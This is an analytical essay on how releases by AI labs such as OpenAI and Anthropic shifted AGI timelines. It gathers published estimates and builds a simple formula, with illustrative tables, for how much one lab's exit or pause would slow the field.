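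Christiano also suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. OpenAI had been considering a chat assistant for the launch of GPT-4, which came fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT attracted $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have attracted the same amount without it, then ChatGPT added only fifteen weeks of that investment, or about $2.9 billion, which is around 1.5% of the AI Index total. For Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks to be right, the release must have brought AGI forward by at least half as long as it brought forward the chatbot, and at most about as long.

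Both men thought the number of companies entering the field might matter more than the weeks. Habryka worried that with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI, governments would find it much harder to regulate it. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that a sudden run of striking AI products could increase public support for regulation.

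### What Anthropic's existence changed

A few months later, people had a similar argument about a whole lab. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) listed a successful, careful AI lab among four ways to reduce the danger. He argued that such a lab could keep its effect on the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Anthropic has since released models that ranked first on prominent indices, so it no longer meets that condition.

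Karnofsky disclosed a personal interest in the question. His wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the post, he called helping AI labs the trickiest idea on his list and the one that could do the most harm. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

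A critic replied that Anthropic had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. His estimate covered about the previous nine months and included the response he expected from OpenAI to Anthropic's latest feature, which let its model read much longer documents. Most of the estimate came from his belief that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic. He thought Google was not yet a serious competitor, so OpenAI could otherwise have relied on its existing products for longer.

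Daily Sabah's 2026 report supports part of the critic's claim. If OpenAI did hurry ChatGPT out because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, and would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, then Anthropic brought a product forward by about three and a half months. But the critic's claim was about advanced AI. Karnofsky thought it was a big leap from a product appearing some months earlier to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arriving earlier by the same amount.

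He reasoned that research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, and that the labs that mattered most already had the money to work at close to full speed. He also thought GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much when it came out, and that image generators were attracting investors too. Karnofsky accepted that early excitement gives people more time to change jobs and raise money, but he thought investment also depends on how good the visible products are, whenever the excitement starts.

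How much sooner an early product release brings advanced AI depends on how close the labs already were to full speed. Suppose a popular product raises the field's pace from 10 units of progress a month to 12. If the product appears three months early, the field makes 6 extra units of progress in those months. At the new pace, 6 units take half a month, so advanced AI arrives about two weeks sooner. If the product instead doubled the pace, advanced AI would arrive a month and a half sooner. The gain would come close to three months only if the field had been almost idle beforehand.

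The critic replied that three months should be the minimum. He expected the gains to compound, because an earlier product brings in money, talent and demand for chips sooner, and better AI then helps build still better AI. Karnofsky did not see how this could produce more than three months. He argued that all those things would happen at some point before transformative AI anyway, so moving each of them forward by three months would bring transformative AI forward by three months at most.

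Karnofsky has the stronger argument about timing. A savings account opened three months early stays three months ahead of an identical one opened later, whatever the interest rate, even though the gap in dollars grows. Compounding would add time only if the early release changed something permanently, for instance by drawing in a company that would otherwise never have competed. Habryka feared that ChatGPT had done this with Google and Microsoft, although both were already heavily involved in AI.

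Karnofsky also pointed out that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed policymakers' attention. He thought regulation depends more on public excitement than research does, so an early release might bring rules forward by more than it brings the technology forward. How much this offsets the faster research depends on whether the rules slow anyone down. The critic doubted they would, because he expected even a careful lab to oppose any rule that substantially slowed its own progress.

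In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky had worried about the same kind of acceleration as the critic. A year later he was less worried because the race had already begun, but he described himself as still ambivalent.

### Estimates in years

Other commenters have given much larger figures. One guessed that OpenAI had shortened the time to AGI by three to seven years by betting on ever larger GPT models and on RLHF, because few other organisations could have made those bets and fewer still would have. He said he had eyeballed the number and asked for better estimates. In the same discussion, someone else thought that Google and others had been only about six months from releasing similar products.

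These two figures differ partly because they describe different counterfactuals. Six months is a reasonable guess for a world without ChatGPT but with GPT-3, since by late 2022 Google had seen GPT-3 and built large language models of its own. The three-year figure is for a world without GPT-3 as well, but it still looks too long, because Cottier's 90% range for GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind ended at 18 months.

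The commenter who proposed three to seven years explained what his estimate depends on by comparing two imaginary worlds. In the first, AGI arrives once computing power becomes cheap enough, so building GPT-3 early gives people an early look at the technology but doesn't change when AGI arrives. In the second, AGI requires a series of discoveries, each building on the last, so making one early makes AGI arrive sooner. He considered both worlds unrealistic but thought the real one was closer to the second.

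A reply questioned whether those years would have been worth having. Much of the safety research done before large language models rested on assumptions about AI that the models later undermined. On this view, OpenAI brought AGI closer but also allowed useful safety research to begin sooner. A few months' delay after that point might be worth more than several years' delay before it.

The estimate of five to ten years, from another forum commenter, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. He thought nobody else was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. He described DeepSeek and other Chinese companies as largely following the leaders, and Meta as pursuing a dead end. He gave OpenAI's o1 as an example of what the others would have missed. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar methods, but he thought they needed a striking demonstration before they would commit vast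 resources.

Later evidence weakens this estimate. DeepSeek had part of its method before o1 appeared, and by 2026 Meta and the makers of the best downloadable models were only months behind. These companies may still have been following the leaders, but they would start from a much stronger position if the leaders stopped.

When one lab stops, the other two can still make the discovery it would have made, so dividing the five to ten years by three doesn't give the effect of one lab stopping. Suppose each of the three labs, working alone, would take three years on average to find the next important idea, and everyone else combined would take nine. If they search independently, and success is equally likely in any month, the average waits are as follows.

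| Leading labs still working | Average wait for the idea | Delay added by the latest exit |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 11 months | – |
| Two | 15 months | 5 months |
| One | 27 months | 12 months |
| None | 9 years | nearly 7 years |

All three exits together delay the idea by about eight years, an average of 32 months each. But the first exit delays it by only about five months, and the last by nearly seven years. The commenter seems to have understood this, because he valued one lab's decision to stop mainly as a step towards getting all three to stop.

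Another participant thought that even labs were too large a unit. He said that small teams had made many of the breakthroughs while working on unpopular ideas, and that the field might have developed very differently if a few of those people had retired. He gave Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's first work on GPT, as an example, and doubted that someone else would have had the same idea a month later.

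### Estimates since 2025

More recent discussion has produced fewer numbers. The undated essay *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, written after DeepSeek had shown how to build reasoning models, answers "at least a little". It says that founding Anthropic probably brought advanced AI forward significantly, but that the company's presence now adds only marginal pressure, mainly on OpenAI. Even a lab that ignores extreme risks has ordinary reasons to fix a buggy product before releasing it, and pressure from a close competitor may lead it to cut that work short.

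The essay also separates how soon advanced AI arrives from how dangerous the race becomes. Anthropic might not change the date if several other labs are already racing. But each additional lab that openly aims for AGI makes the goal seem more realistic, and more companies and governments may join for fear of missing out. The essay presents this effect with more confidence than any change in the date.

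In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that the exit of his employer, Anthropic, might even help its rivals. He imagined them reacting with "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who want to work at the frontier. This is slightly at odds with his 2023 argument. If rivals are already working at nearly full speed, a better chance of winning can't make them much faster, though hiring Anthropic's researchers could.

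In the June 2026 LessWrong debate *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, participants argued about whether a three-month pause would persuade others to stop, but did not estimate how long it would delay the field. One sceptic said only that nobody would feel any safer if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier. Lifland's two figures are therefore the main numerical estimates from this period.

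| Event | Estimated effect | Method | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3, 2020 | Google's and DeepMind's larger language models 6 months earlier (90% range: 1 to 18) | Case studies and expert opinion | Cottier, an outside researcher |
| The same | Other labs moved in this direction about a year early | Personal judgement | Unnamed researcher consulted by Cottier |
| OpenAI bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | AGI 3 to 7 years earlier | Eyeballed guess | Commenter critical of OpenAI |
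| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | World "probably" gained a few months | Recollection | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2022 | Google's chatbot a few months earlier | Recollection | Pichai, Google's chief executive |
| The same | Similar products from Google and others about 6 months earlier | Personal judgement | Forum commenter |
| The same | AGI 1 to 4 weeks earlier | Share of investment, then judgement | Christiano, defending his own research |
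| The same | AGI 8 to 16 weeks earlier | Share of investment, weighted, then judgement | Habryka, a critic of that research |
| Anthropic exists, nine months to mid-2023 | Advanced AI 3 to 5 months earlier | Guess based on product dates | Critic of Karnofsky's post |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stop | AGI 5 to 10 years later | Personal judgement | Commenter who favours stopping |
| Anthropic is still in the race | AGI "at least a little" earlier | Argument without a number | Critic of Anthropic's strategy |
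| Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, 2026 | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Forecasting model | Lifland, AI Futures Project |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model in research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Forecaster's estimate | Lifland |

All of these estimates are informal judgements. Lifland used an explicit model for the training delay and Cottier studied his cases closely, but both had to guess what would have happened otherwise. The estimates also measure different things. Pichai was talking about a product and Cottier about rivals' models, whereas Habryka and Christiano meant the arrival of AGI. By Karnofsky's argument, a shift of several months in a product's release might shift the arrival of AGI by only a few weeks.

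The estimates mostly match the interests of the people who made them. Christiano, who was defending his own work, gave the lowest estimate for ChatGPT's effect on AGI, and critics of the labs gave the largest figures. The more sceptical views are also not fully independent, since Karnofsky wrote that his playbook drew heavily on conversations with Christiano.

Most of the estimates are about the effect of a release or of a lab's existence, and only the one about three labs is about an exit. If Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no Claude, rivals would have learned nothing from the company, and OpenAI would not have heard the rumour that seems to have hurried it. An exit in late 2026 could not undo any of that. But without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and done similar work there.

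## When would one lab's exit slow the field by more than its own share?

How much the field loses when a lab leaves depends on the lab's own share, its pacesetter effect and take-up. Published estimates seldom separate these, but a short calculation can. Its percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured most of these quantities, but it still shows how strong the pacesetter effect would have to be to outweigh the others.

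### Adding up the loss

Set the field's speed before the exit at 1, and let s be the departing lab's own share. The other labs produce 1 − s. Without a pacesetter they slow by a fraction p, while take-up speeds them up by a fraction t, so after the exit they produce (1 − s)(1 − p + t). Subtracting that from 1 gives the field's total slowdown, L:

L = s + (1 − s)(p − t).

The exit multiplier is L ÷ s. It exceeds 1 only if p exceeds t, because otherwise the remaining labs work at least as fast as before. Even a strong pacesetter can have a multiplier below 1, if its rivals gain more from taking over its chips and customers than they lose from no longer having it set the pace.

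Suppose the lab's share is 25% and p is 10%, so the others need about eleven months to do what used to take them ten. If t is 5%, the field slows by 28.75% and the multiplier is 1.15. If t is 15%, the field slows by 21.25% and the multiplier is 0.85.

If the field loses a fraction L of its speed, work that would have taken 24 months takes 24 ÷ (1 − L) months, a delay of 24L ÷ (1 − L). Losing a quarter of the speed delays the work by 8 months rather than 6, because the field must do all of it at three-quarters speed. The delay is about 9.7 months if take-up is 5% and about 6.5 months if it is 15%. In both cases, most of the delay comes from the loss of the lab's own work.

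The multiplier also depends on the lab's size, so a small lab's exit can have a high multiplier even if the field loses little speed. If a lab with a 5% share left and the others slowed by a net 5%, the multiplier would be 1.95, but the field would lose less than 10% of its speed.

### When several labs do the same work

So far the calculation has assumed that each lab works on different problems. If they are all working on the same problems, one lab's exit slows the field only a little.

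Let u be the part of the field's progress that comes from the departing lab and that nobody else duplicates. If the lab's share is 25% and u is 10%, its rivals were already doing the other 15 points' worth of its work themselves. Only u disappears with the lab, so u takes the place of s on the right-hand side:

L = u + (1 − u)(p − t).

The multiplier is still L ÷ s, since the question is whether the field loses more than the lab's share of the output.

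| Work nobody else duplicates | p | t | Field slows by | Exit multiplier | Delay to 24 months' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (all of the lab's work) | 0% | 0% | 25% | 1.00 | 8.0 months |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 28.75% | 1.15 | 9.7 months |
| 25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% | 0.85 | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.40 | 2.7 months |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 0.58 | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 5.5% | 0.22 | 1.4 months |

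Duplication changes the answer far more than the pacesetter effect does. If u is 10%, the field loses more than the lab's 25% only when p − t exceeds (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 17%. If take-up is 5%, the remaining labs would have to slow by about 22%, which means that more than a fifth of the speed of all the other frontier labs would have to be due solely to one competitor.

Duplicated work has some value, because when two labs try the same idea, one of them may get it working sooner than either would alone. Counting such work as worthless therefore somewhat underestimates u and the field's loss.

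### How large is one lab's share?

Computing power is the easiest part of a lab's output to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five labs at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column shows each median as a share of the total for the five.

| Lab | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
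|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

A 25% share is therefore realistic for one of the larger labs, but the ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's share could be from 18% to 36% even if the median estimates for the other four labs are right, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

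The shares also depend on who counts as part of the field. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five labs together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems that recommend posts and videos. A count limited to work on the best models would exclude most of those chips.

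These figures are a year old, and Anthropic's share has probably risen since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Even an up-to-date count of chips wouldn't show how well each lab uses them. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, and the rest to serve customers. METR reported that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which suggests how much differences in efficiency could matter. If Anthropic got twice as much progress from each chip as the other four labs, its share of the five labs' combined output would be about a third instead of a fifth. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and the other labs also use AI in their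 research.

The ranking by revenue is very different. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion, according to quarterly figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. That was about 60% of the two companies' combined revenue for Anthropic, up from about 26% in 2025. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), and OpenAI's was $13 billion. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as these two, by Epoch AI's count.

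A lab's revenue is a better guide to how fast it can grow next year than to what it contributes to the field now. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in a year because its coding agent became popular with businesses, but nobody thinks its part in the field's progress grew that much. Accounting also raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's, since Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors mixed the two methods and put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion when it was about $50 billion.

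New methods are a better input for the calculation. A researcher could list the techniques that most frontier labs use, credit each to the lab that first got it working, and weight it by how much it improved the models. OpenAI would get credit for reasoning at scale and DeepSeek for its GRPO algorithm. But labs now hide most of their methods, so the list would favour those that publish.

### Independent work or copying?

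The obvious way to estimate u is to see how soon other labs get the same results. Rivals have usually matched OpenAI's best general models within seven to fifteen weeks, which suggests that they duplicate most of its work. The gap varies by subject and by follower. The best downloadable models trail the closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, but Epoch AI puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones.

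But a follower may be close behind because it would have got there anyway, or because it is copying. MTS Live's *America First* argues that if Chinese labs depend on public American models for much of their progress, they can keep up with a leader and still be unable to overtake one that stops. An American slowdown might then slow the Chinese labs too, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and credits Chinese labs with several techniques that are now central to American models. It suggests measuring what proportion of a new foreign model derives from what American models have already shown in public. This would be a large step towards knowing p, at least for followers that copy.

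The two explanations lead to opposite results. Take a lab with a 25% share and take-up of 5%:

- If its rivals work independently, u might be 5% and p only 2%. The field then slows by about 2%, and the multiplier is 0.09.
- If they mostly copy, u might be 20% and p 15%. The field slows by 28%, and the multiplier is 1.12.

Release dates alone might show the same gap whether rivals copied the leader or worked independently. Rivals' work before they saw the leader's result is better evidence. DeepSeek's early work on GRPO and the base model that OpenAI had nearly ready when Anthropic announced Mythos both point to independent work. The low multiplier looks closer to the truth than the high one for the leading American labs, but copying is harder to dismiss as an explanation for companies that train on other labs' answers.

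### Where the chips and customers would go

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If one of the two labs closed, its suppliers would still have the chips and would look for new customers. Google could let its own lab use some of the chips it had rented to Anthropic.

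Chips have already moved between rivals this way. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in the spring of 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant saw the deal as a sign that xAI was not close to the lead, since a lab near the front would be unlikely to rent its chips to a competitor.

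If research speed rose in proportion to chips, rivals would work a third faster after taking over all the chips of a lab that held a quarter of the total. Take-up of 5% would then mean they got 15% of the lab's chips, and take-up of 15% would mean they got 45%. With p at 10% and no duplicated work, the multiplier falls below 1 if they get more than 30%.

The other four labs could well get that many of Anthropic's chips. If the chips went to everyone else in proportion to what each was using at the end of 2025, those labs would get between a third and just under half of them. In practice they would probably get more, because they would outbid most other users. Getting all of the chips would give them about a third more than they have, but research also needs people and ideas, so it probably wouldn't make their research a third faster. If speed rose only with the square root of the number of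 chips, getting all of them would add just 15%, and the labs would need about 63% of them to make up for a p of 10%.

An exit would also free up chips that haven't been made yet. According to AI Central, Anthropic has committed to spend $518 billion on infrastructure, including at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. If Anthropic left, its suppliers could offer that capacity to other labs, or they could build less, in which case the chips they didn't order wouldn't speed up anyone else.

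Business customers would move faster than the chips. AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* cites figures from Ramp, which manages company spending, showing that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI fell from 46% to 35% in March 2026 while Anthropic's rose from 24.4% to 30.6%. OpenAI later won business back, and Hindustan Times reported that discounts meant to undercut Anthropic helped double OpenAI's enterprise revenue in one quarter. Some customers would choose neither company and use open models instead. The head of one technology company told Axios that some of these models are "as good without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

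New customers bring in money, but they also use up chips. In a field of four equal labs, each might have 100 chips, half for research and half for serving customers. If one lab leaves and its customers divide evenly among the other three, each remaining lab needs about 17 more chips to serve them. If the remaining labs also split the departed lab's chips, each gets about 33, and its research grows from 50 chips to about 67. If they don't get those chips, each lab's research shrinks to about 33. Take-up could therefore be negative for the first few months. A lab could avoid this by raising prices or, as OpenAI did in September, by turning new subscribers away.

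### Which lab leaves

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of lab. The percentages are guesses, chosen to show how the labs differ.

| Departing lab | s | u | p | t | Field slows by | Exit multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that tries what others doubt | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Close second on the same path as the leader | 25% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
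| Distant follower that keeps its methods secret | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% | almost nothing | 0.00 |
| Distant follower that publishes its methods | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 1.18 |

The first row fits OpenAI at the time of GPT-3. A leader that is only a few weeks ahead of rivals pursuing the same approach belongs in the second row.

A close second's exit could still let the leader relax, because in several of the race models firms try hardest when they are level. With four or five labs near the front, the effect would be small, so p in that row is only 5%.

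The lab in the last row has the highest multiplier, although its exit slows the field only a quarter as much as the leader's would. Because its own share is so small, its multiplier passes 1 if its exit slows everyone else by just over 2%, net of take-up. DeepSeek may have been such a lab in early 2025, when it published its method for training R1. Its exit would have slowed the field less if Moonshot or Alibaba would soon have published something equally useful.

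### Why it leaves

A lab that stops for safety reasons may keep its chips and most of its staff for work on AI safety. It might also keep selling its existing models. Rivals would then take over few of its resources or customers at first. But customers move quickly to newer models, so many would switch to rivals within a year.

One lab's exit could lead its rivals to slow down or speed up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, they should slow down when it stops. The June proposal for a three-month pause relied on rivals following Anthropic's example, but according to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

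Rivals might even speed up, which would make p negative. In the simple contest described earlier, the remaining competitors spend more when one leaves. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, a leader that showed its rivals convincing evidence of danger when it left would be more likely to slow them than one that simply stopped.

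A commercial collapse would release nearly everything at once, including chips, customers, researchers and investors' money. In October 2026 OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, and AI Central wrote that investors were saving their money for Anthropic's share sale. Without Anthropic, some of that money might have gone to OpenAI.

The same investors might instead conclude that frontier AI isn't profitable. Business Today reported that shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell on the news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion. If a lower revenue figure at one lab could cause that, the failure of a leading lab would cause a much larger fall. Investors would probably distinguish between a lab that failed through bad management and one that failed because customers wouldn't pay enough for its models, as drug companies distinguish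 between a rival that drops a drug for commercial reasons and one that drops it because its mechanism didn't work.

The table below compares these exits for a leader with a 25% share, assuming rivals duplicate all but 10 percentage points of it. Here p includes every change in rivals' own pace that the exit causes, for instance because they follow the leader's example or lose investors.

| Reason for the exit, and response | p | t | Field slows by | Exit multiplier |
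|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety; rivals take the warning and ease off | 15% | 2% | 21.7% | 0.87 |
| Safety; rivals sprint to take the lead | −5% | 2% | 3.7% | 0.15 |
| Commercial collapse; investors abandon other labs too | 20% | 15% | 14.5% | 0.58 |
| Commercial collapse; investors move to other labs | 10% | 15% | 5.5% | 0.22 |

Even when rivals heed the warning, the multiplier stays below 1 because they were already duplicating more than half of the lab's work. Results vary most for a safety exit because its effect depends most on how other people respond.

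### When another lab takes the lead

The formula holds p constant, but the remaining labs will soon have a new leader. If a lab sets the pace simply by being first, the new leader will set it too once its lead is large enough for the others to notice.

Suppose a new leader is in place after four months, a little longer than any other company has needed to match OpenAI's best general models since o1. With u at 10% and t at 5%, the field runs 14.5% slower for those four months and 5.5% slower after that. Work that would have taken 24 months arrives about 1.8 months late, compared with 4.1 months if the pacesetter effect, p, never faded and 1.4 months if there were no such effect. The loss of the pacesetter accounts for less than two weeks of the delay.

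Take-up tends to grow over the same months, as contracts end and researchers change jobs, so a multiplier that starts above 1 may fall below 1 within a year. The extra slowdown would last longer if the old leader had been the only lab willing to take a certain kind of risk, because the new leader might not be willing to take it.

Lower spending would take longer to slow the field. If rivals felt less pressure and ordered fewer data centres in the first four months, the effect would appear only a year or two later, when those data centres would have opened. By then a new leader might have pushed orders back up, but the field could not fully recover the lost time.

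A pause gives p hardly any time to appear. If a lab with a u of 10% stopped all its work for six weeks and nobody reacted, the field would lose a tenth of six weeks, or about four days. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay, which stopped only part of its work, is similar, at two or three days. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. A few more weeks would add to the loss at the same rate. The loss would grow faster only if rivals began to doubt that Anthropic was coming back and changed their plans.
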